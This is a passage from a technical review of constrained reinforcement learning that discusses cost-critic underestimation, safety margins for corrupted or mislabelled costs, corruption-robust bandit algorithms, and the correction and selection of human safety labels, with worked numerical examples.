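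Wu and colleagues prove that if $\rho$ is large enough, the changes to the policy and the multiplier shrink steadily near a locally optimal policy. The proof treats training as a continuous process and doesn't cover the critics' errors. In their experiments, removing the correction caused severe swings in performance, while setting $\rho$ too high made reward grow more slowly.

A steadier policy also brings the critics' estimates closer together, because the robot keeps visiting similar states and the critics receive more data about them. As the standard deviation falls, the margin shrinks and the learner can use more of its real budget. On two tasks, Wu and colleagues observed the spread between critics falling towards zero and the raised estimate approaching the measured cost.

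On one of those tasks, however, the estimate did not exceed the measured cost early in training, even with the margin. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sparse costs, which make the critic harder to train. If the robot has recorded few contacts, all the critics may estimate a cost near zero. Their agreement can therefore result from too few recorded violations rather than from a safe policy.

### How CAL performed

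Wu and colleagues tested CAL on Safety Gym tasks and on simulated robots with speed limits, using six training runs per task. When data were limited, CAL outperformed three other off-policy algorithms on every task. One of these was a stronger version of SAC-Lagrangian that adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller. CAL also earned about as much reward as the best on-policy methods, with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training. None of the on-policy methods met the constraint on every task, even with 5 million steps.

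CAL usually updates its networks 20 times for each step the robot takes, more often than the other methods, which could have explained its advantage. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the off-policy methods on two tasks with 1, 10 and 20 updates per step. More updates increased the other methods' rewards but did not make them better at satisfying the constraints.

CAL was also tested on a commercial advertising platform, where a policy bids for advertising slots and has to meet each advertiser's target return. The platform could change the policy only once a week, so an unsafe policy would stay in use for days. In the fourth week, CAL missed the target in 17.3% of cases, a modest improvement on the 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. Its reward, measured in advertiser payments, was more than twice that of any of the four.

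### Remembering where the costs were high

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* argues that overestimating costs is useful near a hazard, because it keeps the robot away, but discourages harmless exploration elsewhere. The paper's method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), therefore raises costs only near states where the robot has already made contact with a hazard.

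The program stores the states with a positive recorded cost from the previous policy's runs. When the robot enters a new state, the program finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates an extra cost:

$$c^{I}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001 ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state. (The program first compresses the states to make the search faster.) If all ten are at a distance of 0.03, the extra cost is about 2.3 before the program rescales it. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.1. The critic's training target then becomes

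$$y=c+\beta c^{I}+\gamma\,\hat Q_c(s',a').$$

The weight $\beta$ rises when the critic's estimate is below the cost measured in recent runs and falls when the estimate is above it. The formula multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma^n$ after $n$ updates, so the extra cost shrinks toward zero. The proof that the critic converges to the true cost relies on this decay and assumes a finite number of states, each visited infinitely often.

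Another theorem limits how far one policy update can exceed the budget:

$$J^C(\pi_{k+1})\le d-b+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $b$ is the expected total of the extra costs, $\varphi$ limits how much the policy can change, and $\epsilon$ is the new policy's largest absolute average cost advantage in any state. CPO has a similar bound without $b$, so MICE's is tighter. But with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varphi=0.01$, as in the experiments, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound allows an excess of up to $140-b$, which is little protection when the budget is 25.

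The experimental results are more encouraging. The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four speed-limited robots, with six training runs per method, 10 million steps per run and a cost limit of 25. On the navigation tasks, MICE substantially reduced violations and matched or exceeded the comparison methods' reward. On the speed-limited robots, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its critic's error also moved towards zero.

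Two further tests help explain the improvement. In the first, replacing the memory-based cost with a fixed value of 3, 5 or 15 reduced reward, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. A fixed value gives the policy no information about where the hazards are. The second test used the higher estimate from two critics, a common remedy adapted from reward learning. This reduced the underestimation on two navigation tasks but did not remove it. According to the paper, this is because the two networks change slowly and their errors remain correlated.

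### When caution flattens the cost estimates

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that conservative critics can stall learning. The policy improves by following the slope of the cost estimate, which shows how a small change in the action would change the cost. Suppose a safe action has a cost of 5 and a nearby unsafe one has a cost of 20. If a conservative critic raises the estimates to 18 and 21, the difference shrinks from 15 to 3, and the policy gets a much weaker signal about how to change its action.

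Their uncertain safety critic applies less caution where it has enough data. It gives each recorded state and action an uncertainty score,

$$u=g^{\top}\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}+\delta I\Big)^{-1}g ,$$

where $g$ describes how the critic's output would respond to small changes in its parameters, the $g_i$ describe the same for the other samples in the batch, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\delta$ is a small constant. The score is low when the batch contains many similar samples. For example, take $\delta=1$ and a $g$ of length 1. If 99 samples in the batch have the same $g$, the score is 0.01. If every $g_i$ is at right angles to $g$, the score is 1.

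The weight on the conservative part of the critic's training is $\log(1+u)$, doubled when the predicted cost is above the batch average. The unfamiliar sample in the example therefore gets about 70 times as much weight as the familiar one. After each update, the program also estimates the costs of the most uncertain samples from nearby samples with more reliable predictions, then moves the critic a limited distance towards those estimates.

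Bethell and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary safety critic, a conservative safety critic, and DDPG, a standard algorithm that they ran without a constraint. The table gives the average reward, with the cost in parentheses.

| Task | DDPG, no constraint | Safety critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 (5.36) | 7.54 (5.65) | 8.65 (5.28) | 8.84 (5.05) |
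| CarButton1 | 6.20 (9.50) | 5.12 (5.96) | 5.48 (5.57) | 6.38 (6.01) |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 (10.30) | 2.48 (4.04) | 6.45 (6.49) | 7.69 (6.32) |
| FetchReach | −4.36 (8.19) | 1.98 (3.18) | −1.53 (3.91) | 3.92 (3.20) |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 (21.82) | 3.19 (0.32) | 4.13 (2.71) | 3.76 (0.20) |

The uncertain critic usually gave a better combination of reward and cost, but its safety gain is easy to overstate. The abstract reports about 40% fewer violations, and in the text a figure of nearly 40% comes from the comparison with unconstrained DDPG on CarButton1. On that task, both older safety critics had slightly lower costs than the uncertain critic, whose clearer benefit was in reward.

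The evidence about flattened slopes is mixed. On CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of the hazards with the true one. The error in the slopes was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 0.10 for the uncertain one, which supports their account of how caution affects the estimates. But the distorted slopes didn't stall learning, at least on this task. The agent trained with the conservative critic earned a reward of 8.65, more than with the ordinary critic and almost as much as with the uncertain one.

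### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the agent learns only from recorded runs and cannot try an action to find out its cost. If the critic underestimates the cost of an action that the recordings don't contain, no new data will correct the error before the designers deploy the policy. Methods for this setting therefore raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes DRCORL, a method that is cautious in three ways. When training the cost critic, it adds a term that raises the estimates for actions the new policy would choose. It also uses an ensemble's average plus $k$ standard deviations, as CAL does, to decide whether the policy is over budget. Finally, it models the recorded behaviour with a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating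 images, and penalizes the policy for moving away from that behaviour.

DRCORL was safe on all four speed-limited robots in a test with a cost limit of 10. Its costs were between 0 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is the limit. An earlier method called CPQ, which also assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions, was safe on three. CPQ's caution reduced its normalized reward on Walker2D to 0.08, compared with 0.74 for DRCORL, and did not prevent a cost of 14.7 on HalfCheetah. The comparison doesn't show which of DRCORL's three precautions made the difference.

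Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, generate artificial examples of unsafe and unfamiliar behaviour, and train the critic to keep their average cost above a threshold. They show that each update raises the estimate for a state and action to

$$y+\frac{\lambda_c}{2}\cdot\frac{d^{v}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)},$$

where $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target, $\lambda_c$ is a multiplier that enforces the threshold, and the fraction compares how common the pair is in the generated examples and in the recordings. With $\lambda_c=2$, a pair that makes up 1% of the generated examples and 0.1% of the recordings has its estimate raised by 10. If it makes up 10% of the recordings, the increase is only 0.1.

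The method labels an example unsafe based on the largest discounted cost in the recordings within a fixed number of steps ahead. With a discount of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, a contact with a cost of 1 marks up to 13 preceding steps as unsafe, if the method looks that far ahead. The critic therefore gets unsafe labels earlier than it would from the step labels alone. However, if the sensor misses an isolated contact, all of those steps count as safe.

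### Why agreement between critics doesn't show that the labels are right

All these methods assume that the recorded costs are correct. Suppose the robot should also avoid driving over a power cable, but the floor sensor detects only hazards and nobody labels the cable. If each run includes 20 contacts with hazards and 15 with the cable, the true cost is 35, but the program records 20.

At first, the robot has rarely crossed the cable, and the critics in an ensemble may estimate the future cost of doing so as 2, 8 and 14. CAL would treat the crossing as risky because these estimates vary widely. After hundreds of crossings with a recorded cost of zero, every critic would have learned to predict no added cost for crossing. Their estimates for the whole run might then be 19.8, 20.0 and 20.2, and with $k=2$ CAL's estimate would be 20.3. The value of $k$ would have to be above 30 for that estimate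 to exceed the budget of 25. Adding critics would not help, because they would be trained on the same records.

The standard deviation measures how much the estimates depend on the critics' starting weights, and that dependence shrinks as data accumulate, whether or not the labels are right. If a sensor consistently misses 20% of contacts, for example, every critic converges to 80% of the true cost with enough data.

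MICE would not protect the robot from the cable either, because its memory contains only states with a positive recorded cost. The paper acknowledges that real costs may be noisy and suggests storing states by their expected total future cost instead. This would reduce the effect of isolated errors, but the total is still based on the recorded costs, so the memory would still leave out the cable. Bethell and colleagues' method would apply little caution because the crossings would be familiar. The offline methods might keep the robot away from the cable if crossings were rare in the recordings, but not if the operators drove over it every day.

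The test that revealed underestimation in SAC-Lagrangian and CPO compares the critic's estimate with the average cost of fresh runs. If the same sensor records those runs, the test won't detect the error in the cost labels, because both figures will be 20.

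## Setting a margin for corrupted or uncertain costs

A designer who knows a sensor's miss and false-alarm rates can use a formula to convert the recorded cost into the true cost. Often, though, the designer knows only how large the errors can get. The usual remedy is then to train with a cost budget below the real one, leaving a margin that covers the largest possible errors.

### A limit on the error at each step

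Suppose that for every state and action, the estimated cost $\hat c$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true cost $c$. A policy's true and estimated totals come from the same runs, so they differ only through these errors:

$$\big|\hat J^C(\pi)-J^C(\pi)\big|=\Big|\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t(\hat c_t-c_t)\Big]\Big|\le\sum_{t}\gamma^t\epsilon=\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the totals differ by at most 5. If the real budget is 25, the designer trains with a budget of 20, and any policy that meets it has a true cost of at most 25. (These are discounted costs, so a budget of 25 allows an average cost of 0.25 per step. That would suit a continuous cost such as the robot's depth inside a hazard, but it is ten times looser than a limit of 25 contacts in 1,000 steps.)

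The bound holds for every policy because it doesn't depend on where the robot goes. Unlike the average miss rate in the two-route example, $\epsilon$ covers even the place where the cost labels are least accurate. But this makes $\epsilon$ hard to know, since the designer needs a limit that holds for every state and action the robot might reach, including those nobody has tested.

Zero-mean noise doesn't count towards $\epsilon$, because only the expected error at each state and action affects the expected total cost. For safety, $\epsilon$ only has to limit underestimates of the cost.

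Even so, the margin is often far too large. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 allows a total error of 50, twice the robot's budget of 25 contacts. Binary labels have a similar problem. Suppose a sensor misses 20% of contacts at random, so the expected error is 0.2 on an unsafe step and zero on a safe one. A designer who knows this can set the recorded budget at 80% of the real one, or 20 contacts. If the designer knows only that the expected error never exceeds 0.2, they have to subtract $0.2/(1-0.99)=20$ and train with a budget of 5, because the bound allows for an error of 0.2 on every step, even though most steps are safe and have no contact to miss.

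Collecting more data doesn't shrink this margin, whereas a margin based on disagreement between critics shrinks as they converge.

### When no policy meets the smaller budget

The tightened problem has a solution only if some policy has an estimated cost of 20 or less. If the safest policy has an estimated cost of 22, the robot can meet the original budget of 25 but not the tightened budget of 20. The multiplier then grows without limit, as it did when false alarms used up the budget.

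*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) defines the feasibility parameter, $\rho$, as the distance between the budget and the lowest achievable cost. If the margin is larger than $\rho$, no policy can meet the tightened budget. With a budget of 25 and a lowest estimated cost of 12, $\rho$ is 13, and a margin of 5 reduces it to 8. Before choosing a margin, a designer can estimate $\rho$ by training one policy to minimize estimated cost and ignore reward.

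The requirement is stricter in terms of true cost, because a policy with a true cost of 16 could have an estimated cost of 21, which is over the tightened budget. The tightened problem is guaranteed a solution only if some policy has a true cost of 15 or less, so the safest policy must be under the real budget by at least twice the margin.

### What the margin costs in reward

The multiplier at the optimum is the reward that one more unit of budget would add. If it is 0.4 at a budget of 25, a margin of five units reduces the reward by about $0.4\times5=2$ units.

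This first-order estimate is also a lower bound on the loss, by the inequality from Tercan and Ozay. As the budget shrinks, the robot has to give up increasingly valuable shortcuts, so the multiplier rises or stays the same. If the multiplier is 0.6 at a budget of 20, the loss from the margin is at most $0.6\times5=3$. A designer who trains with both budgets can use the two multipliers to bound the loss between 2 and 3, provided both have converged.

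A margin can reduce reward much more when the safest policy's cost is already close to the budget, because the upper bound on the optimal multiplier is inversely proportional to $\rho$, the gap between the two. Reducing $\rho$ from 13 to 8 raises that bound by about 60%.

The multiplier also gives a rough estimate of how much reward a better sensor would add. With $\gamma=0.99$, reducing $\epsilon$ by 0.01 frees one unit of budget, which is worth about 0.4 units of reward.

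### Why a limit on the total error allows a smaller margin

In the earlier corruption example, someone could delete up to five contacts from the log of each run. The total error is therefore at most 5, so a recorded budget of 20 is enough for a run of any length. A per-step bound would allow for an error of 1,000 over 1,000 steps, because the error on any single step can be as large as 1.

Designers can also combine the two kinds of limit. Chow, Pavone and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Safety Versus Performance*, plan routes for robots that must reach their targets before a deadline. Driving faster saves time but makes failures more likely. The constrained cost is travel time, which the planners know only approximately. Each state and action has its own cap $\bar e(s,a)$ on how far the true cost can exceed the estimate, and the errors for all state-action pairs add up to at most $\Gamma$:

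$$\mathcal U=\Big\{e:\;0\le e(s,a)\le\bar e(s,a),\;\;\sum_{s,a}e(s,a)\le\Gamma\Big\}.$$

An error counts once towards $\Gamma$, but it adds to the total cost every time the robot visits that state and takes that action.

Chow and colleagues solve for the expected number of visits to each pair, $n(s,a)$, because total reward and total cost are both linear in these numbers. In the notation used here, the problem is

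$$\max_{n\ge0}\sum_{s,a}n(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{e\in\mathcal U}\sum_{s,a}n(s,a)\big(\hat c(s,a)+e(s,a)\big)\le d .$$

Further constraints make the visits consistent with the starting state and the transition probabilities. The resulting policy picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $n(s,a)/\sum_{a'}n(s,a')$.

To see how large the margin is, suppose the robot passes through four places, with one action in each. Its discounted visits to them are 40, 30, 20 and 10, which add up to $1/(1-0.99)=100$. If each cost could be 0.05 too low, the margin would be $0.05\times100=5$, as before. Now suppose the four errors add up to at most $\Gamma=0.1$. The worst case puts the full 0.05 on each of the two most visited places, so the margin is

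$$0.05\times40+0.05\times30=3.5 .$$

The recorded budget is then 21.5 instead of 20. With a multiplier of 0.4, the extra 1.5 units of budget add about 0.6 units of reward. If $\Gamma$ were 0.2, every error could reach its cap and the margin would return to 5.

The margin now depends on the policy. If the robot spread its visits evenly, with 25 in each place, the worst case would be only $0.1\times25=2.5$. This steers the program away from policies that rely heavily on a few cost estimates, which helps protect against the selection effect in the two-route example.

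The worst case inside the constraint is awkward to compute directly, because there can be exponentially many ways to distribute the errors. Chow and colleagues transform the problem so that the number of constraints grows only linearly with its size. Linear-programming duality offers one way to do this. The margin equals the smallest value of

$$\Gamma z+\sum_{s,a}\bar e(s,a)\,y(s,a)$$

over nonnegative $z$ and $y$ with $z+y(s,a)\ge n(s,a)$ for every pair. In the example, $z=20$, with $y=20$ and $10$ for the two most visited places, gives $0.1\times20+0.05\times30=3.5$ again. The program can choose $z$ and $y$ together with $n$, so the whole problem is an ordinary linear program. It does require a finite set of states and known transition probabilities, which rules out most of the simulated robots in the earlier experiments.

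Engineers could plausibly find the caps for travel times by driving each stretch repeatedly and noting the range. The limit on the total error, $\Gamma$, is harder to justify. Chow and colleagues say the designer chooses $\Gamma$ to trade robustness against performance, on the grounds that the costs are unlikely to all reach their worst values at once. That is reasonable if the errors have separate causes, but if one dirty lens affects every place, all the errors can reach their caps together, and only the full margin of 5 is safe.

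### Learning from costs that change between runs

A learner that estimates costs from its own experience may average good readings with bad ones. Stradi and colleagues study a learner that completes $K$ runs, picks a new policy for each run, and observes rewards and costs only for the steps it takes. The expected cost of a state and action can change arbitrarily from run to run. With one constraint, their measure of corruption is the total distance between these expected costs and the closest fixed cost function:

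$$C_{\text{cost}}=\min_{g}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s,a}\big|\mathbb{E}[c_k(s,a)]-g(s,a)\big| .$$

$C$ is the larger of $C_{\text{cost}}$ and the same quantity for rewards. For example, suppose contact at one hazard normally has a recorded cost of 1, but dirt on the sensor makes it record 0 in 50 of 10,000 runs. The closest fixed cost is 1, so $C_{\text{cost}}=50$. If the dirt affects ten state-action pairs in the same way, $C_{\text{cost}}=500$.

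$C_{\text{cost}}$ measures changes in the cost, so a steady error doesn't add to it. A sensor that misses 20% of contacts in every run has $C_{\text{cost}}=0$, and the guarantees below would apply to its recorded cost without accounting for the missed contacts. Stradi and colleagues also treat the changing costs as real. If the changes are false readings of a fixed true cost, and that true cost is the closest fixed function, the total true violation can exceed the recorded one by up to $C_{\text{cost}}$.

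Their algorithm, NS-SOPS, averages the recorded costs for each pair and gives each average a confidence width:

$$\xi=\min\Big\{1,\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KS/\delta)}{2N}}+\frac{C}{N}+\frac{C}{K}\Big\}.$$

$N$ is the number of runs that visited the pair so far, $S$ is the number of pairs, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The square root accounts for sampling noise. The term $C/N$ allows for the possibility that all the corruption affected this pair, and $C/K$ accounts for the gap between the uncorrupted cost and the average over all runs. With $K=10{,}000$, $S=100$, $\delta=0.05$ and $N=1{,}000$, the width is 0.094 without corruption and 0.149 with $C=50$.

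NS-SOPS subtracts this width from the average recorded cost, which has the opposite effect to a margin. For example, a pair with an average recorded cost of 0.20 is treated as costing 0.051. Before each run, the algorithm chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that meet the budget at these reduced costs. With high probability, these include the best safe policy. The algorithm therefore tries policies that may be over budget, and rules out those that are as visits accumulate and the widths shrink.

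The guarantee therefore limits the total violation over all the runs and allows unsafe ones along the way. Stradi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the regret and the violation are at most of order

$$\sqrt K+C ,$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. Regret is measured here against the best fixed policy that meets the budget on average, and safer runs cannot offset the violations in others. If $C$ stays fixed, the bound on violation per run shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. If $C$ grows in proportion to $K$, the guarantee becomes useless. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu that no algorithm can make both averages vanish when the constraints change arbitrarily.

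The omitted factors are large. The full bound multiplies $C$ by $S\ln K$, which is about 920 before constants for 100 pairs and 10,000 runs. The result shows how violations grow with corruption, but a designer can't use it to predict how many contacts a particular robot will make.

### Guessing the corruption too low or too high

NS-SOPS needs $C$ as an input, and a high guess is unsafe, unlike with an ordinary margin. If the true $C$ is 50 but the designer enters 500, the width in the example rises from 0.149 to about 0.64, and a pair with a recorded cost of 0.6 is treated as having zero cost. The bounds on violation and regret then both depend on the guess of 500.

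A guess that is too low leaves the bound on violation at the same order, but it can reduce the reward because the narrower widths may exclude the best safe policy. Stradi and colleagues call the algorithm with a high guess "too conservative". This could mislead a safety engineer, because they explain elsewhere in the paper that copies with high guesses may choose policies that break the constraint and earn large rewards.

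Stradi and colleagues also give a method for an unknown $C$. It keeps several copies of NS-SOPS, each with a different guess for $C$ (2, 4, 8 and so on), which means 14 copies for 10,000 runs. Before each run, it picks one copy at random, favoring those that have scored well, and only that copy learns from the result. The score combines lost reward with a penalty for estimated violation. If the penalty is too small, the method will favor copies with high guesses that earn reward by breaking the constraint. They prove that a penalty of the largest possible reward divided by $\rho$ is enough to remove this advantage, and their algorithm uses a slightly larger one.

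The combined method has bounds of the same order, with larger hidden factors. It requires the designer to know $\rho$, or at least a lower bound on it, instead of $C$. This is usually easier to find, since the designer may already have a very cautious policy and can measure its cost. But the guarantee still contains the unknown $C$, so the designer cannot calculate how much violation it permits.

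### Separating changes in the constraint from changes in reward

The 2024 measure, $C$, included changes in reward, so constantly changing rewards could make the bounds useless even if the safety constraint never changed. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that counts only changes in the constraint. Its results are for multi-armed bandits, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and the choice doesn't affect which options come next.

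If the learner sees the reward and constraint violation of every option after each round, the regret and violation are both of order $\sqrt K+C$ over $K$ rounds. The algorithm doesn't need to know $C$. It uses ordinary confidence widths, so the best safe strategy may temporarily drop out of the permitted set. The learning rule limits the resulting loss by adapting quickly when the strategy returns.

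A robot usually sees only the result of the action it took. In that case, the bound on violation stays at $\sqrt K+C$, but the bound on regret rises to $\sqrt K+C\sqrt K$. With 10,000 rounds and $C=50$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound is 5,100 out of a possible 10,000. At $C=100$, it is 10,100, which is more than the maximum possible regret and therefore uninformative.

The algorithm starts by choosing options uniformly at random for about $K^\beta$ rounds, and $\beta=1/2$ gives the bounds above. For larger $\beta$, the regret bound is $K^\beta+CK^{1-\beta}$ and the violation bound is $K^\beta+C$. In the example, raising $\beta$ to $3/4$ lowers the regret bound from 5,100 to 1,500 but raises the violation bound from 150 to 1,050. The random phase includes unsafe options, so a designer who expects heavy corruption has to accept more violations to learn which options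 are good. The algorithm can run without an estimate of $C$, but the designer needs a rough one to choose $\beta$ well.

### Corrupted records of a limited resource

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, study a learner that sees some information about each round, then picks an action that earns a reward and uses up limited resources. They keep the true cost and the recorded cost separate throughout. For example, an advertising system might repeatedly buy an expensive advertisement that is recorded as cheap, while its recorded spending stays within budget.

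The learner may act only while at least one unit of every recorded budget remains, and no action uses more than one unit. Otherwise, it does nothing for the remaining rounds. Recorded use therefore never exceeds the operating budget $B^{\text{op}}$. If the errors in the records add up to at most $\Gamma_b$, then

$$\text{true use}\;\le\;\text{recorded use}+\Gamma_b\;\le\;B^{\text{op}}+\Gamma_b ,$$

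and setting $B^{\text{op}}=B-\Gamma_b$ keeps true use within the real budget $B$. This holds for every sequence of rounds, whereas a Lagrange multiplier controls only the average. In the log example, it would mean parking the robot after 20 recorded contacts. The rule requires a safe way to stop, which a parked robot has and an aircraft in flight doesn't.

The reward lost to the margin is the difference between the best expected rewards with budgets $B$ and $B^{\text{op}}$. If there is one resource and the margin is 2% of its budget, the learner loses at most 2% of the best expected reward, because it could follow the original plan and do nothing in a random 2% of rounds.

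Wang and colleagues ran simulations of 20,000 rounds without this margin. When the records understated use, recorded use stayed within budget, but at the highest level of corruption average true use exceeded it by about 361 units. This was close to the theoretical limit of about 364 units, the sum of the errors. When the records overstated use, the learner stopped up to 341 rounds early on average.

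Their full method, ROPD, also widens its confidence intervals according to a supplied limit on the total corruption in rewards and resource use. In the main test, the corruption made the best action appear to earn less reward and use more resources than it did. At the highest level of corruption tested, ROPD lost 1.33% of the best achievable reward, while a method that made no allowance for corruption lost 2.01%.

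Most of that gap came from ROPD's wider intervals, which improved its choices even on clean data. With clean data and no allowance for corruption, both methods lost 0.76%. When Wang and colleagues ran ROPD on clean data with the same allowance as before, it lost only about 0.18%. Corruption then added 1.15 percentage points to ROPD's loss and 1.25 to the other method's. It added 1.11 points for a version that protected only the reward estimates, slightly less than for the full method.

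Another test compared errors in rewards with errors in resource use, scaled to have equal weight in the theory. For every method tested, errors in resource use increased the loss by about 0.55 percentage points, and errors in rewards increased it by less than 0.1. This supports the earlier argument that errors in a constrained cost do more damage. ROPD did not reduce the effect, since errors in resource use increased its loss slightly more than the unprotected method's.

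When the corruption is unknown, Wang and colleagues combine several guesses at it, as Stradi and colleagues do, but in Wang and colleagues' method all the guesses share the same data. Over 80,000 rounds, the highest level of corruption increased this method's loss by 1.31 percentage points, compared with 2.57 for the unprotected method. Comparing the guesses still noticeably reduces the method's performance, so Wang and colleagues don't claim that it earns more overall.

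Adapting in this way helps with reward but cannot set the safety margin, which requires a value for $\Gamma_b$. Wang and colleagues note that the learner cannot calculate the corruption because it never observes the clean outcomes. The value has to come from another source, such as a second meter or a month-end invoice.

### Deliberately falsified costs

The margin $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ covers any errors within the limit, even those chosen by someone who knows the policy. A margin protects the budget, but the agent may still learn a different policy than it would have with the true costs.

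The same limit applies to the agent Huang and Zhu study, which has no budget. Changing costs by at most $\epsilon$ per step moves each estimate of long-run cost by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent will therefore still choose an action if its estimated long-run cost is lower than every alternative's by more than twice that amount. For $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the difference would have to exceed 10, so many close decisions could change.

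Testing a sensor in normal use can support a limit on its accidental errors, but not on deliberate changes by someone with access to the log. If the designer knows only that each recorded cost must lie between 0 and 1, then $\epsilon=1$ and the margin is 100, the largest discounted cost possible. A useful limit has to come from restrictions on access. For example, suppose a separate contact counter, which nobody with access to the log can alter, stops training whenever the log is more than five contacts short. The designer could then justify a margin of five contacts per run, as long as the counter doesn't miss any.

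## Correcting labels and auditing the result

To set a margin, a designer needs only an upper bound on the size of the errors. If they can also get some trustworthy labels, for example by having a second reviewer study slow-motion video, they can estimate the error rates and correct for them. They can also use trustworthy labels to estimate how much of a dataset is safe and how often the finished robot breaks its limit.

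### Correcting each label

Suppose the second reviewer's labels show that the floor sensor has a false-alarm rate of $f=0.01$ and a miss rate of $m=0.2$. The program can then replace each recorded label, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, with

$$\tilde c=\frac{\text{label}-f}{1-f-m}.$$

An unsafe label becomes $0.99/0.79\approx1.253$ and a safe label becomes $-0.01/0.79\approx-0.013$. The sensor labels a truly unsafe step correctly 80% of the time, so the average corrected cost of such a step is $0.8\times1.253-0.2\times0.013\approx1$. For a truly safe step, the average is $0.01\times1.253-0.99\times0.013$, which is zero apart from rounding. This correction applies the earlier formula for the robot's true cost to one step at a time.

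The training code has to keep the small negative costs. If it replaces them with zero, a robot with 25 real contacts gets a corrected total of about 37.

When the error rates are the same everywhere, the designer can change the budget instead of the labels, with the same result. A corrected total of 25 corresponds to $10+0.79\times25=29.75$ recorded contacts. Correcting individual labels is more useful when the rates vary by place. On a patch of floor where the sensor misses half of all contacts, an unsafe label is corrected to about 2, so the robot no longer gains by moving its contacts there. But if the sensor never registers anything on the patch, then $m=1$ and $f=0$, the correction's denominator is zero, and only labels from another source can help.

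The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate $f$. If the real rate is 1.5% but the designer uses 1%, each safe step adds $0.005/0.79\approx0.006$ to the total, or about 6 over a run. The robot then has to reduce its real contacts to about 19. If the real rate is 0.5%, the total is about 6 too low and the robot can make 31 contacts. The correction is much less sensitive to the miss rate. Using 20% when the real rate is 25% raises the robot's contacts only to about 27.

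To estimate $f$ to within 0.005 with 95% confidence, the reviewer has to check about 1,500 safe steps. Estimating $m$ to within 0.05 takes about 250 unsafe steps. If the robot makes 25 contacts per run, a random sample would need about 10,000 steps to include 250 unsafe ones. Checking only the recorded contacts isn't enough, because the missed ones are recorded as safe. If errors come in bursts, the sampled steps should also come from many runs.

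Wang, Liu and Li developed this kind of correction for rewards in the same work as the CartPole experiment. Their experiments had no cost budget, so they don't show how well a constrained learner performs when the estimated rates are wrong. The rates can also change during training, as they did when the robot moved from route A to route B, so the designer has to re-estimate them as the policy changes.

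### Choosing which runs to label

Reviewers can rarely label every run, so the program has to choose which ones to show them. RLSF chooses runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. With continuous measurements, almost every state would be new, so Chirra and colleagues first convert each state into a short binary code:

$$\phi(s)=\operatorname{sign}(As).$$

$A$ is a matrix of random numbers, and each row produces one digit of the code. States that point in similar directions are more likely to get the same code. For example, two states 10 degrees apart have the same 16-digit code about 40% of the time. A state is novel if no labelled run contains its code. Longer codes separate states more finely, so more runs count as novel and reviewers have more to label.

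The number of label requests falls as the robot runs out of new places to visit. Chirra and colleagues compared this rule, called novelty sampling, with choosing runs at random and with choosing runs where the cost model's predictions were closest to 50–50. Novelty sampling performed best, using about 1,950 requests against a budget of 2,000 for the other methods. The comparison used only three seeds, and the labels were correct.

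This rule could fail when labels are wrong. If a reviewer misses the first contact with a new hazard, the states around it still become familiar, and the program is less likely to ask about them again. With a 20% miss rate, this would happen at one new hazard in five. If two reviewers judged each novel run independently and either could mark it unsafe, both would miss only one hazard in 25.

TraCeS chooses runs by the uncertainty of their predicted cost instead. Its cost model gives each step a distribution of possible costs rather than a single number. Low and colleagues rank the runs by

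$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t\operatorname{Var}(\tilde C_t)}}{\sum_t\mathbb{E}[\tilde C_t]},$$

where $\tilde C_t$ is the predicted cost of step $t$, and send the highest-ranked runs for labelling. This favours runs whose predicted cost depends on a few steps. Suppose each step's standard deviation is half its mean. If one step accounts for nearly all of the cost, the ratio is about 0.5, but if 100 steps contribute equally, it is only 0.05.

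On the eight tasks with label counts in Low and colleagues' main results, TraCeS used an average of 2,749 to 5,830 labelled runs, depending on the task. The simpler model that learned a cost and a threshold used 6,000 or 12,000. TraCeS used about two-thirds fewer labelled runs on one Car Circle task but only 4% fewer on Walker2d. The two methods also use different cost models, so the choice of runs may not explain the whole reduction. Low and colleagues note that their score measures the spread of one model's predictions, not disagreement between several models. If that model confidently predicts zero cost for a hazard, the score would give reviewers no reason to check the hazard.

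Labels chosen by either rule are useful for training, but they give misleading estimates of error and violation rates. If 10% of all runs are unsafe but half of the selected runs are, the selected labels would overstate the violation rate by a factor of five. A designer therefore needs a separate random sample to measure these rates.

### Asking before acting

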